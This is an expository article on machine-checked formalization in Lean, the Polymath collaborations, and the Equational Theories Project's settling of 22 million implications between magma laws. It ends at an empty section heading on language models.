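# Machine-Checked Formalization and Mass Mathematical Collaboration

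## Proof assistants and how mathematicians collaborated before them

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing mathematics as code. A person types definitions, the statement of a theorem and its proof, and the program checks each step of the proof against a fixed set of logical rules. Mathematicians call this formalization. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light are proof assistants, but most recent large volunteer projects use another one, Lean. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*.

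For a long time, most mathematicians thought formalizing a result took far more effort than it was worth. It now takes little enough effort that groups of volunteers use proof assistants to work together. In 2024, the Equational Theories Project used Lean to settle 22 million small questions in algebra. Supporters of this approach argue that if a machine checks a proof, nobody needs to know or trust the person who wrote it, so strangers can do mathematics together in larger numbers than was practical before. Judging that argument requires knowing exactly what the machine checks and how mathematicians managed without it.

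### What Lean does with a proof

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, the notes to a lecture at MIT, give a very short theorem as an example. With some of the names changed, it reads:

```lean
variable {p q : Prop}
theorem swap_halves (pair : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro pair.right pair.left
```

The first line introduces p and q as propositions, claims that may be true or false. The second line names the theorem and states it. The part in parentheses is the assumption: the name "pair" stands for a proof that p and q both hold (∧ means "and"). The conclusion, that q and p both hold, comes after the colon. Everything after the sign := is the proof. In the third line, pair.right is the right half of the assumed proof, which proves q, and pair.left is the left half, which proves p. And.intro joins the two into a proof of "q and p".

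If the author had written the halves in the other order, the third line would prove "p and q". That claim is also true, but line two states a different conclusion, so Lean would report an error.

This is based on the idea that a statement is a type, in the programming sense that 7 has the type "natural number", and that a proof is a value of that type. Checking a proof then means checking that the value has its declared type.

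Before that check, a part of Lean called the elaborator translates the user's code into a much simpler core language and fills in whatever the user left out. In the example, it expands the third line into a longer expression that names p and q explicitly at every step. Users can leave out much more with commands called tactics, which are small programs that construct proofs. Freer and Subramanian use two tactics to prove in a single line that encrypting a one-bit message twice with the same key gives back the original message. One tactic splits the problem into four cases, first by the value of the message and then by the value of the key, and the other settles each case by computing both sides of the equation.

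The elaborator's output goes to the kernel, the small program that checks whether the proof is valid. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that, for a theorem, the kernel works out the type of the proof and compares it with the statement the user declared. The kernel accepts the theorem if the two agree under the rules of the logic and rejects it otherwise. Users don't have to trust the tactics, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof that a tactic produces.

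Users still have to trust the kernel, which is why its developers keep it small. Freer and Subramanian put it at about 8,000 lines of C++. Even a small kernel can contain a fault, and The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* lists independent versions in other programming languages that people can run as a cross-check. Rocq Prover's *Core language* describes the same division in Rocq, which also has a convenient outer language and a strict inner one.

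### The statement and its proof

A kernel's approval establishes that the proof proves the statement as written. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* notes that Lean can show that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". A second example from Freer and Subramanian illustrates this gap.

```lean
def odd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k + 1
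example : odd 3 := ⟨1, by decide⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as odd if there is some k for which n equals 2k + 1. The second line proves that 3 is odd by supplying k = 1 and leaving the arithmetic to a tactic. Suppose someone forgets the "+ 1" in the definition. Then 4 is "odd", with k = 2, and the kernel will accept a proof of this because the proof is correct. The kernel doesn't check whether the definition matches the usual meaning of "odd", so a human reader has to notice the mistake. Freer and Subramanian call this danger specification risk. The risk is to faithfulness, the match between a formal statement and the informal claim behind it.

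A post in the Zulip Chat Archive, the record of Lean's main discussion forum, points out that it does not matter how Lean translates a proof, so long as it translates the definitions and the theorem statement correctly. A reviewer who receives a thousand-line proof from a stranger can therefore skip most of it, and should spend the time on the statement and every definition that the statement uses. This advice assumes that the stranger is honest. *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for proofs from contributors who might be trying to deceive, and it places unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category.

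### Mathlib and the tools of a shared project

Few people who formalize a theorem start from nothing. Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics in Lean that volunteers write and review, and anyone can build on it. By Freer and Subramanian's count, it held 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors in March 2026. It still has gaps, and a missing prerequisite can take more work to formalize than the theorem that depends on it.

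Even with the library, formal writing is slow for a beginner. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes the first attempt by Terence Tao, a UCLA mathematician and Fields Medal winner, in October 2023. Tao expected to formalize a ten-page paper of his own in a week, but it took him nearly a month. He had little trouble with the hard parts of the argument but struggled with the obvious ones. He had to search Mathlib for a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one) to show that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3, and Lean kept rejecting his code because he had not specified whether a "3" was an integer, a natural number or a real number.

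Groups usually plan a larger formalization with a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that splits a proof into small linked statements and shows which of them have been formalized. When Tao organized volunteers to formalize another of his results in November 2023, he cut the proof into lemmas of about five lines, where an ordinary paper might have lemmas of twenty. Lean lets a user write "sorry" in place of a proof, so one person can state a lemma, a second can prove it, and a third can meanwhile build on it as if it were finished. A command that lists everything a theorem depends on shows whether any "sorry" remains.

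The code sits in a shared repository, usually on the website GitHub. Contributors edit a copy and then submit a pull request, a proposed change to the shared version that the project's maintainers can read, discuss, and merge or refuse.

Continuous integration is a set of scripts that test every pull request automatically. In a Lean project, the scripts compile the new code together with the old, so the kernel checks each proof before any maintainer opens the file. *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends adding a program at this stage that runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, to catch some bugs and simple tricks that the first check can miss.

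In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) describe a "standard" recipe that combines these tools: a repository with a blueprint, an open forum for handing out tasks, and pull requests from the general public that continuous integration verifies. They add from experience that many small lemmas work better than a few large ones, and that the group should debate and settle its key definitions early, since everything else will depend on them.

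### Small teams and referees

In most mathematics, two or three people who know each other work on a problem in private, read each other's arguments, write a paper and send it to a journal, where an editor asks one or more experts to read it. All of the checking is done by reading, and much of it depends on who the authors are.

Almost every mathematician relies on colleagues, journals and plausible outlines of proofs when accepting almost every result. *The "Bounded Gaps Between Primes" Polymath Project* (Polymath, 2014), a collection of participants' recollections published under a group pseudonym, documents one example. In May 2013 Tao began to get emails about a breakthrough by Yitang Zhang, who had shown that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 70 million apart. Tao was sceptical at first, because many earlier arguments about the problem had turned out to be wrong and Zhang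 had published little in the area for over a decade. Then a trusted friend told him that the *Annals of Mathematics* had apparently refereed and accepted the paper, and passed on some details of the method. On that basis, Tao posted a short public comment about the result before the journal had put the paper online.

The system works, but not for large groups. Bolan and colleagues give three reasons why big collaborations are rare in mathematics: high barriers to entry, a standard of complete rigour, and ways of working that do not scale.

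### The Polymath projects

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and another Fields medallist, asked on his blog whether "massively collaborative mathematics" was possible. He proposed to post an unsolved problem and let anyone with something to say about it join in. Gowers and the writer Michael Nielsen later wrote in *Nature* that open-source projects such as Linux and Wikipedia had inspired the idea (reprinted in Open Access News, *More on the Polymath project*, 2009).

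Gowers knew that some problems suit big groups, such as the search for record primes on thousands of idle computers. But as quoted in Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, he was interested in the harder case of a problem that does not naturally break up into a vast number of subtasks. Hartnett reports that Tao, in a comment on the original post, wrote that the key was instead to find problems that generate simpler sub-problems "which can largely be worked on in parallel". The formalization projects of the 2020s have mostly followed Tao's advice.

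The first project, Polymath1, began on 1 February 2009. Its goal was a more elementary proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which guarantees a certain kind of line inside any sufficiently dense part of a high-dimensional grid. According to *Hack Away at the Edges*, nobody commented for seven hours. Then a mathematician in British Columbia posted a suggestion, a high-school teacher in Arizona followed fifteen minutes later, and Tao joined three minutes after that. Over the next 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments. After about six weeks, Gowers announced that the problem was probably solved, though writing up the proof took closer to six months.

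Anyone could join this collaboration, but the people who stayed were mostly colleagues. Nielsen (2009), in *The Polymath project*, counted 23 people with notable contributions after seven weeks, a very large number for one piece of mathematics. But he also quoted Gowers, who had expected dozens of contributors and found that the number "settled down to a handful, all of whom I knew personally".

The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* set out how later projects should run. Each had a research thread for ideas, a discussion thread for questions and planning, and a wiki for settled results. The ideal comment was a "quantum of progress", an insight small enough for others to absorb and complete enough for them to take further. Half-formed and even wrong ideas were welcome. Any paper would appear under a pseudonym, because nobody could objectively measure each person's contribution.

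Polymath8 showed how much the format could achieve on a problem that could be divided into parts. It began in 2013 with the aim of improving Zhang's bound of 70 million on the gap between primes. The participants split into five groups, which Tao compares to a factory production line. When one group sharpened an estimate, the next used it to get a better value for its own part of the argument, and the last group turned the result into a new bound on the gap. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, whose expertise lay mostly elsewhere, joined because the last step was an essentially self-contained problem that he knew how to attack by computer. The bound fell to 4,680 within a few months, and later to 246 with the help of a new method from James Maynard. The first paper ran to 163 pages, but no participant had to keep all of it in mind during the research.

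Someone still had to check that the pieces were right. Moderators officially had light duties, such as repairing badly formatted comments and opening new threads, but Hartnett writes that the only protection against error was a moderator carefully checking all the work, and that this bottleneck undermined the whole idea. Recollections from Polymath8 suggest that the checking was somewhat more widely shared. Readers quickly caught slips in Tao's posts, and Gergely Harcos, a number theorist in Budapest who likes to check every line, describes himself as an early referee for the project. He also posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. The polymath blog had buttons for marking a comment "Useful" or "Needs Work" in an attempt to crowdsource the checking, but visitors used them partly to show which comments they liked.

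However mathematicians shared the checking, it still relied on experts reading the proofs. This worked for a project the size of Polymath8, which had perhaps a dozen or two active participants and about fifty comments a day at its peak, and took up several months of Tao's time. The Equational Theories Project had more than twenty million statements to verify, and Bolan and colleagues concluded in their full report that human moderators could not do the checking.

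## Why machine checking should let strangers work together

One wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. Tao calls mathematics "very fragile" for this reason in an interview partly reprinted in Math Scholar's *Terence Tao’s vision of AI assistants in research mathematics*. If a hundred people each write one piece of a proof, any of them could make such a mistake, and even correct pieces may not fit together. In the 2026 keynote *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao notes that in other sciences a data point can be slightly off without doing much harm.

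Co-authors check each other's work, which limits how many people can collaborate. Tao (2024) writes in *Machine assisted proof* that a mathematical collaboration rarely has more than about five people, partly because each has to trust and verify the work of all the others. If each person writes one part and reads everyone else's, a group of five does 20 readings and a group of fifty does 2,450. Trust can replace some of the reading, but Tao says in Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’* that for this "you have to know somebody personally".

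A kernel can replace most of this reading. Tao's main example was a project he led in November 2023 to formalize the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR), which describes sets of numbers whose pairwise sums often coincide. More than 20 people contributed, and Tao didn't read their proofs line by line. Lean could check the finished project in about half an hour.

Machine checking leaves collaborators with less to read but makes proofs harder to write. In 2024 Tao estimated that writing a correct formal proof was about 20 times as hard as writing a correct informal one. A large group can still save effort overall because its members can divide the writing, whereas without machine checking each new member gives everyone else more to read. Formal proofs have also become easier to write since 2024. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) describes formalization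 by AI as a practical reality.

### An example with 1,000 lemmas

Suppose a result needs 1,000 lemmas, and each lemma has a 1% chance of being wrong after its authors have checked it in the ordinary way. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the result. The chance that every lemma is right is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

Now suppose the group formalizes everything. The kernel checks the 1,000 proofs, and people only have to check 20 definitions and headline statements. If they make mistakes at the same rate, the chance that all 20 are right is

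0.99^20 ≈ 0.82, or about 82%.

The 1% is only an illustration, and the other assumptions make ordinary mathematics look worse than it is. Many errors can be fixed. Tao recalls that the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem included hundreds of pages of hand-checked calculations, which turned out to contain several errors, all fixable. Errors also cluster, and if a few careless authors write most of the bad lemmas, the formula underestimates the chance that a project contains no errors.

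Mathematicians can also reread everything. If each extra reader catches nine in ten of the remaining errors, two extra readers cut the error rate to 0.01% per lemma and raise the chance of a fully correct result to 90%, but they have to do 2,000 more readings. When the kernel checks the proofs, the group can concentrate on rereading the 20 formal statements. Two extra readers then need only 40 readings to raise the chance that all the statements are correct from 82% to 99.8%.

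### Formal statements as interfaces

Machine checking would be of limited use if every contributor had to understand the whole proof first. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, said in a 2018 Scientific American interview that about ten people understood his work. Yet about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists formalized a theorem he thought might be his most important. They finished the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in July 2022.

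*Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics*, by the project's leaders, Commelin and Topaz (2023), explains how they divided the work. A formal statement acts as a software interface does, specifying what other people may rely on and hiding how someone will deliver it. For example, the project needed to know that certain objects form an "abelian category", a setting in which many standard algebraic tools work. The team could state this in one line, with a "sorry" in place of the proof, and people could start using the tools immediately while others split the missing proof into six smaller claims and proved them separately.

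Once Lean has checked a lemma, later proofs can use its statement but nothing from inside its proof. In an ordinary paper, an author may write that a fact follows "by the proof of" some lemma, because the proof shows more than the lemma states, and the reader then has to go through that proof too. In Lean, anyone who needs the stronger fact has to state it separately, so a newcomer can work from the statements alone.

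Tao (2023) called this "decoupling" in a social media post during the PFR project. People who understood the overall argument could improve the blueprint without knowing Lean, Lean experts could work on the code without knowing the field, and others could prove a lemma without following the rest. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2022), contributors who don't see the big picture still "have insurance: everything fits together". This answers Tao's worry about a hundred uncoordinated pieces, as long as the group agrees on the statements that connect them.

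### When the statements change

Changing a shared definition can break the work of everyone who used it. For example, the headline theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment uses an algebraic construction called Ext, and the team had a working definition of it when they found that they needed a more general one. Commelin and Topaz explain that Lean flags every proof that such a change breaks, while proofs that use only the agreed properties of Ext should keep working. The damage from a late change therefore takes time to repair, but the change doesn't leave hidden errors.

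Participants in the Equational Theories Project developed their own theory of free magmas, a kind of algebraic structure, before realizing that Mathlib already had one. Bolan and colleagues write that by then it didn't seem worth rewriting the code.

When people formalize a known proof, the organizers can write most of the statements before the volunteers arrive. This is harder in new research, because nobody knows yet which lemmas the proof will need. The Equational Theories Project couldn't plan its proofs in advance for this reason, but it could still divide the work because it began with a complete list of 22 million questions, which most open problems don't have.

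In a December post on the Lean forum, *Using ITPs for large scale collaborations*, Rute (2024) asked how far anyone had tested Tao's idea on new mathematics. The one reply named only the Equational Theories Project. Bolan and colleagues also count the Busy Beaver Challenge, a crowdsourced study of how long very small programs can run before they stop, though its participants formalized their work only late in the project.

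### How much people still have to read

The example assumed 20 definitions and main statements. Some famous theorems come close to this ideal. For instance, anyone who knows basic arithmetic can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, although its proof draws on several branches of mathematics.

The main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment also takes only a few lines of Lean to state, but it depends on several thousand definitions. Most come from Mathlib, where other people have already reviewed and used them. New definitions haven't had that review and use. If a project adds 200 of them and each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is about 13%.

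Someone could also write a wrong definition on purpose. The main theorem says that certain Ext groups are zero. Commelin and Topaz point out that "evil" contributors could have defined Ext so that it was always zero, which would make the theorem trivially true.

To reassure readers, the team proved a set of short, familiar facts about the objects in the theorem. One is that a particular Ext group is the integers modulo n, which is not zero when n is greater than 1, so the sabotaged definition would fail this test. Commelin and Topaz compare the method to the duck test: if a definition behaves in all the expected ways, it is probably the right one. Passing these tests doesn't prove that the definitions are right, but reading the tests takes far less work than reading several thousand definitions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) similarly advises people to test AI-generated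 Lean code before relying on it.

Even so, most people who believe a formalized theorem will not have inspected it. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a claim because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". That is true, but Tao's argument only requires that the amount of trust not grow with the number of contributors. Readers rely on the same kernel and on whoever reviewed the statements, whether five people or five hundred wrote the proofs.

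### Whether any correct proof will do

An ugly proof establishes a theorem just as well as an elegant one, which may be enough for a small lemma that nobody will use again. Tao uses the term "merely true" formalization for work done only to establish that a result is true, and he contrasts it with projects where the code should also be readable and reusable.

Many mathematicians want to understand a theorem as well as know that it is true. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that academic mathematics is about understanding, and that answers are useful but are not its main value. Commelin and Topaz see an opportunity for authors to concentrate on explaining a proof once the kernel has checked that it is correct, though someone still has to write the explanation.

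Code that passes the kernel can also be too long to use comfortably. Hales reports that an AI formalization of a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions was about 500,000 lines long before pruning cut it to about 200,000. An AI formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib. According to Tao, AI agents often divide a proof differently from an existing project and may prove the same fact repeatedly instead of stating one general lemma. This can make their code hard to combine with other people's, even when all of it is correct.

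Tao also worries that a correct but unreadable proof could discourage people from writing a better one. He imagines an AI system producing a million lines of tangled code that prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is spread over many papers. Because mathematicians get most of their credit for being first, fewer volunteers would then want to spend years on a clean version.

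### The jobs left to people

Even with a perfect kernel, people still have to choose the goal, write the definitions, allot the tasks and make the result usable.

Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof of any statement, so its acceptance doesn't show that the statement was worth proving. When Tao announced the Equational Theories Project, the mathematician John Baez said that it seemed "like a colossal waste of time". Hartnett reports that Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of formal mathematics, was fascinated by the social experiment but bored by the algebra.

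Definitions have to be convenient as well as correct. The Equational Theories Project studied sets with a single operation. The organizers defined a new operation rather than use Mathlib's existing notation for multiplication, because some of their examples already had an ordinary multiplication and they needed to keep the two apart. The kernel would have accepted either choice, but making a good one took knowledge of both the algebra and Lean.

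Somebody also has to stop volunteers from duplicating work. Two people could spend a week on the same lemma, and the kernel would accept both proofs. In the PFR project, Tao posted lists of open lemmas, volunteers claimed them in replies, and he recorded the claims by hand. By the end of the month he was writing little code and mostly looking for tasks to give people. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says the mathematician in this role becomes something like a "program manager" who designs the project while people around the world "fill the holes".

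The organizer still has to attract volunteers, because a kernel makes it safe to accept a stranger's work but gives the stranger no reason to contribute. Johan Commelin, who co-led the Liquid Tensor Experiment, told Tao that the PFR project had received so much help because it was high-profile. Commelin also warned that it was unclear how people who formalize proofs would get credit when they applied for academic jobs.

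After the kernel accepts a proof, people still have to make it usable. Bolan and colleagues write that maintainers should replace certain commands whose behaviour may change when Mathlib is updated, because such a change could break a working proof. Experienced maintainers may also suggest shorter proofs. They also have to check the programs around Lean, because a simple indexing mistake in one of these could produce many false conjectures and misdirect volunteers. This work brings back some of the human reading that the kernel was supposed to remove, so a project that wants code other people can build on can still run short of reviewers.

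## The Equational Theories Project: the problem and how it was solved

The Equational Theories Project tested whether strangers could use a proof assistant to do new mathematics. Its subject needs very few definitions, so a reader can check most of the formal statements at a glance.

A magma is a set with one binary operation, a rule that takes any two elements and returns an element of the same set. The project writes the operation as ◇. The integers with subtraction are a magma, and so is any finite set with an arbitrary multiplication table. An equational law is an identity such as the commutative law x◇y = y◇x or the associative law x◇(y◇z) = (x◇y)◇z. A magma satisfies a law if the identity holds for every choice of elements. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

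The participants studied every law that uses the operation at most four times. There are 4,694 of these, if laws that differ only in the names of their variables or the order of their sides count as one. Each has a number; the commutative law is E43 and the associative law is E4512. The participants wanted to know, for each ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second. There are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 such pairs.

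Bolan and colleagues trace the idea to a question posted on the website MathOverflow in July 2023 about whether any law lies strictly between the associative law and the constant law x◇y = z◇w. Earlier researchers had worked out the implications among 60 laws of one family, but apparently nobody had tried to do this for thousands. Tao launched the project on 25 September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Equational theories project*, a copy of the project's own description. The participants answered the last question on 14 April 2025.

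### Two easy cases

Commutativity does not imply associativity. To see this, take the set {0, 1} with the operation NAND, for which x◇y is 0 if x and y are both 1, and is 1 otherwise. The order of x and y makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. But

(0◇0)◇1 = 1◇1 = 0, while 0◇(0◇1) = 0◇1 = 1.

A single counterexample like this refutes an implication, but proving one requires an argument that covers every magma. For example, the law x = y◇z implies every law on the list. If a and b are any two elements of a magma that satisfies it, then a and b both equal c◇d for any c and d, so a = b. The magma therefore has only one element, and every law holds in it trivially. The same argument works for any law in which x stands alone on one side and doesn't appear on the other.

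Other laws also force all elements to be equal, but less obviously. In total, 1,496 laws have this effect. One is E1689, x = (y◇x)◇((x◇z)◇z). Every known proof that E1689 forces all elements to be equal had come from a computer, and the participants rewrote one so that a person could follow it.

A theorem of Garrett Birkhoff guarantees that one of these two kinds of evidence always exists. *Rózsa* (Kissas 2026) explains that either a finite series of substitutions leads from the first law to the second, or some magma satisfies the first and violates the second. But the series can be very long, the magma can be infinite, and no algorithm can decide every question of this kind. The participants therefore had to search for proofs and counterexamples without knowing which they would find.

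### From 22 million questions to 600,000 theorems

One answer often settles many other questions. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. It follows that if A implies B but not C, then B doesn't imply C either.

Reversing every product in a law gives its dual. For example, the dual of x = x◇y is x = y◇x. If one law implies another, the dual of the first implies the dual of the second, because reversing a magma's operation gives another magma. Proving or refuting an implication between two laws therefore also settles the implication between their duals.

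With these two shortcuts, the participants had to formally prove only 10,657 implications and disprove 586,925. Counting the 4,694 cases in which a law implies itself, Bolan and colleagues report that 8,178,279 implications (37.12%) are true and 13,855,357 are false.

Lean would have taken too long to compile 22 million separate theorems, so its kernel checked about 600,000, and programs outside Lean derive the remaining answers from those. Nobody has formally verified these programs, so the correctness of the complete table depends on them as well as on the kernel. However, the rules they apply are simple, and a web tool lists the Lean theorems behind any particular answer. Bolan and colleagues note that someone could in principle prove the whole table inside Lean.

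### Brute force

The easiest way to refute implications was to try small multiplication tables. The table of a magma with n elements has n² entries, each with n possible values, so there are 16 tables of size 2, 19,683 of size 3 and about 4.3 billion of size 4. The participants tested all of them in 165 hours of processor time.

Each table can refute many implications. If a table satisfies 100 of the laws and violates the other 4,594, it shows that none of the 100 implies any of the 4,594, which refutes 459,400 implications. A set of 524 tables was enough to refute 13,632,566 implications. Bolan and colleagues give this as 96.3% of the false ones, but by their own totals it is 98.4%.

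Checking every table becomes infeasible at size 5, where there are about 3 × 10^17 tables. Sampling them at random didn't help much, because a random table usually satisfies very few laws, and smaller tables had generally covered those laws already.

The brute-force way to prove true implications is to substitute one law into another in every possible way. A program that did this proved about 15,000 implications directly, and about four million more followed by transitivity.

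### Automated theorem provers

The participants relied much more on automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs by themselves. Two of these, Vampire and Prover9, assume that the desired conclusion is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction.

For example, Vampire proved that E999, x = y◇((z◇w)◇(y◇x)), implies E86, x = y◇(z◇(y◇x)). Under E999, an arbitrary element x equals a product, so every element of the magma is a product. The term z◇w can therefore be any element, and replacing it with a single variable gives E86. Vampire found this in one step by combining E999 with a copy of itself.

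With its default settings, Prover9 could prove everything that a given law implies in at most a second, except for four laws that took somewhat longer. A companion program, Mace4, searches for finite counterexamples.

These provers are complicated and can contain bugs, so the participants wrote scripts that turned a prover's output into a Lean proof, which the kernel then checked. This catches faulty proofs but not mistakes in how a question is written. For example, if a variable has no explicit "for all", Prover9 applies one to the whole formula, which can change the meaning of a formula of the form "A if and only if B". Participants made this mistake while working on the one question about finite magmas that they never answered, and got false proofs.

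The provers were also slower when inexperienced people used them. The participants used theoretical arguments to construct a 232-element counterexample showing that E1518, x = (y◇y)◇(x◇(y◇x)), does not imply E47. The smallest counterexample has only 15 elements. Mace4 at first couldn't finish checking size 11 in seven hours. When the participants gave it two facts that follow from E1518 in any finite magma, it finished size 11 in under a second, and searching size 15 became easily feasible.

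Specialists might have solved the problem with far fewer human ideas. *Case Study* (2026) ran Vampire on the project's problems again. Its search for finite counterexamples refuted 13,854,015 implications, or 99.99% of the false ones. Another 304 could be refuted only by a different method. In these cases Vampire derived every consequence it needed to consider without finding a contradiction, which shows that a counterexample exists. The rerun had the advantage that every answer was already known, but it suggests that the volume of work alone didn't require a crowd.

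### Linear models

Mathematicians can search larger magmas if they consider only tables that come from a formula. The most productive formula was x◇y = ax + by, where a and b are fixed coefficients and the arithmetic is often modulo a prime number.

Take E1286, x = y◇(((x◇y)◇x)◇y), which does not imply the idempotent law x = x◇x. No table with fewer than seven elements can show this. But let x◇y = x + 7y modulo 11. Working outwards from the innermost bracket,

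- x◇y = x + 7y
- (x◇y)◇x = 8x + 7y
- ((x◇y)◇x)◇y = 8x + 14y = 8x + 3y
- y◇(((x◇y)◇x)◇y) = y + 7(8x + 3y) = 56x + 22y = x.

The magma satisfies E1286, but 1◇1 = 8, so it isn't idempotent. There are 11^121 possible tables with 11 elements, but a computer can find this counterexample almost immediately by trying the 121 choices of a and b.

Some false implications have no linear counterexample, however, because every linear model that satisfies the first law also satisfies the second.

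### Infinite counterexamples

Some false implications have no finite counterexample of any kind. One is the claim that E1648, x = (x◇y)◇((x◇y)◇y), implies E206, x = (x◇(x◇y))◇y.

The counterexample uses the integers. Let x◇y be the integer one step from x in the direction away from y, or x itself if x = y. If y > x, then x◇y = x − 1 and (x◇y)◇y = x − 2, and (x − 1)◇(x − 2) moves back up to x. The case where y is smaller works the same way, so E1648 always holds. But if x = 0 and y = 1, then 0◇1 = −1, 0◇(−1) = 1 and 1◇1 = 1, whereas E206 requires the final result to be 0.

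In a finite magma, E1648 does imply E206. E1648 gives x in terms of y and x◇y, so for a fixed y, different values of x give different values of x◇y. Because the magma is finite, x◇y then takes every value as x varies. Let w = x◇y. Then E1648 becomes x = w◇(w◇y), and multiplying by y on the right gives w = (w◇(w◇y))◇y, which is E206 with w in place of x. Since w can be any element, E206 holds throughout the magma. The argument fails for the integers because, with y = 1, the operation never produces 0 or 2.

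### Greedy constructions

Few infinite counterexamples are this simple to describe. The participants built many of the others one entry at a time, using what they call a greedy construction.

Bolan and colleagues give the example of E73, x = y◇(y◇(x◇y)), which does not imply E4380, x◇(x◇x) = (x◇x)◇x. Begin with the elements 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a table that is blank except for four entries:

0◇0 = 1, 0◇1 = 2, 0◇2 = 0, 1◇0 = 3.

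These entries already violate E4380, because 0◇(0◇0) = 0◇1 = 2 and (0◇0)◇0 = 1◇0 = 3. The task is to fill in the rest of the table without violating E73.

The construction fills in a blank a◇b by adding a new element c to the magma and setting a◇b = c. If b is the product d◇a for some d, then E73 requires a◇(a◇(d◇a)) = d, which becomes a◇c = d, so that entry is filled in too. Each new element creates more blanks, but if they are filled in a suitable order, every blank eventually gets a value. The finished table is infinite, satisfies E73 and still violates E4380.

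The construction would fail if b were equal to both d◇a and e◇a for different elements d and e, because a◇c would then need two values. The participants therefore added a rule that two different elements never give the same result when multiplied by a on the right, and checked that each step preserves it. In harder cases, a new rule could lead to conflicts that needed further rules, and the process was not guaranteed to end.

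People checking these rules by hand often overlooked cases. Bolan and colleagues write that the automated provers and Lean revealed important gaps, some of which required major revisions. Marco Petracci, a participant who wrote a thesis about the project, reports that formalizing the greedy proof that E1516 does not imply E255 exposed errors in the informal version. Lean therefore helped the people writing the proofs as well as those deciding whether to accept them.

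### The hardest cases

By 16 October 2024, three weeks after the launch, only 362 of the 22 million questions had no known answer. The participants needed another six months to answer the rest and formalize everything. About two dozen refutations required delicate constructions of their own.

One new technique, which the participants call magma cohomology, starts with a small magma that satisfies both laws and enlarges it. Consider E1110, x = y◇((y◇(x◇x))◇y), and E1629, x = (x◇x)◇((x◇x)◇x). The operation x◇y = 3x − y modulo 5 satisfies both. Now take pairs of numbers modulo 5 and define

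(x, s)◇(y, t) = (3x − y, 3s − t + f(x, y)),

where f is a function still to be chosen. The new magma satisfies E1110 if the 25 values of f solve a certain system of linear equations, and it satisfies E1629 if they solve a different system. A computer can compare the two sets of solutions and pick an f that works for E1110 but not for E1629, which gives a counterexample with 25 elements.

The hardest case was showing that E1729, x = (y◇y)◇((y◇x)◇y), does not imply E817, x = x◇((x◇x)◇(x◇x)). The participants first chose a smaller magma to serve as the set of squares, the elements of the form x◇x. They then added other elements, chose the square of each, and filled in the products between squares and non-squares, followed by the remaining products between non-squares. Several of these stages needed their own greedy constructions. The refutation took several months to find and formalize. Several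 contributors wrote its Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

### The question left open for finite magmas

The participants also worked out which laws imply which for finite magmas. They found 820 further implications that hold in this case but not in general. They could not decide whether E677, x = y◇(x◇((y◇x)◇y)), implies E255, x = ((x◇x)◇x)◇x, for finite magmas, or the equivalent question for the duals of these laws. A greedy construction gives an infinite counterexample, but the method doesn't produce finite ones.

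Tao (2024), in *FINITE*, a discussion thread on the Lean forum, found a simpler way to look at the problem. In a finite magma that satisfies E677, multiplying on the left by a fixed element never gives the same result twice, so one can cancel it. Suppose that some y satisfies y◇x = x. Then E677 becomes

x = y◇(x◇(x◇y)),

and since x is also y◇x, cancelling y gives x = x◇(x◇y). Setting y equal to x in the original law gives x = x◇(x◇((x◇x)◇x)). Comparing the two and cancelling x twice shows that y = (x◇x)◇x. The assumption y◇x = x is then exactly E255.

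A counterexample therefore needs an element x for which y◇x is never x. This rules out any finite magma in which one can also cancel on the right. Linear models can't work, and the participants also tried magma cohomology and random changes to known examples, without success. Even ordinary examples of magmas that satisfy E677 were scarce at first. The smallest with more than one element has five, and none has six.

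The thread continued for more than a year. Participants combined small examples into larger ones and eventually had examples of dozens of sizes up to 100. In February 2026 David Renshaw reported that he and George Tsoukalas, with some help from AI, had constructed several in which right cancellation fails, though these did not settle the question. A participant's paper the following month, *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* (2026), still listed the question as open.

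In December 2026, the mathematician David Roberts announced on his blog, theHigherGeometer, that some finite magmas satisfy E677 but violate E255 (*Finite-case Equational Theories Project complete!*, 2026). So the implication is false for finite magmas, as the participants had tentatively conjectured, and the finite table is now complete.

Questions remain about the 57,882 laws that use the operation five times. Some of these laws have infinite models but no finite ones with more than one element. According to *Trace-Tree Magmas* (2026), the project left 96 laws for which nobody knew whether an infinite model existed, and new constructions have settled 28 of them. *ALPS* (2026) reports that Vampire settled another open case, a law and its dual, in about eight seconds.

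### Language models and a small neural network

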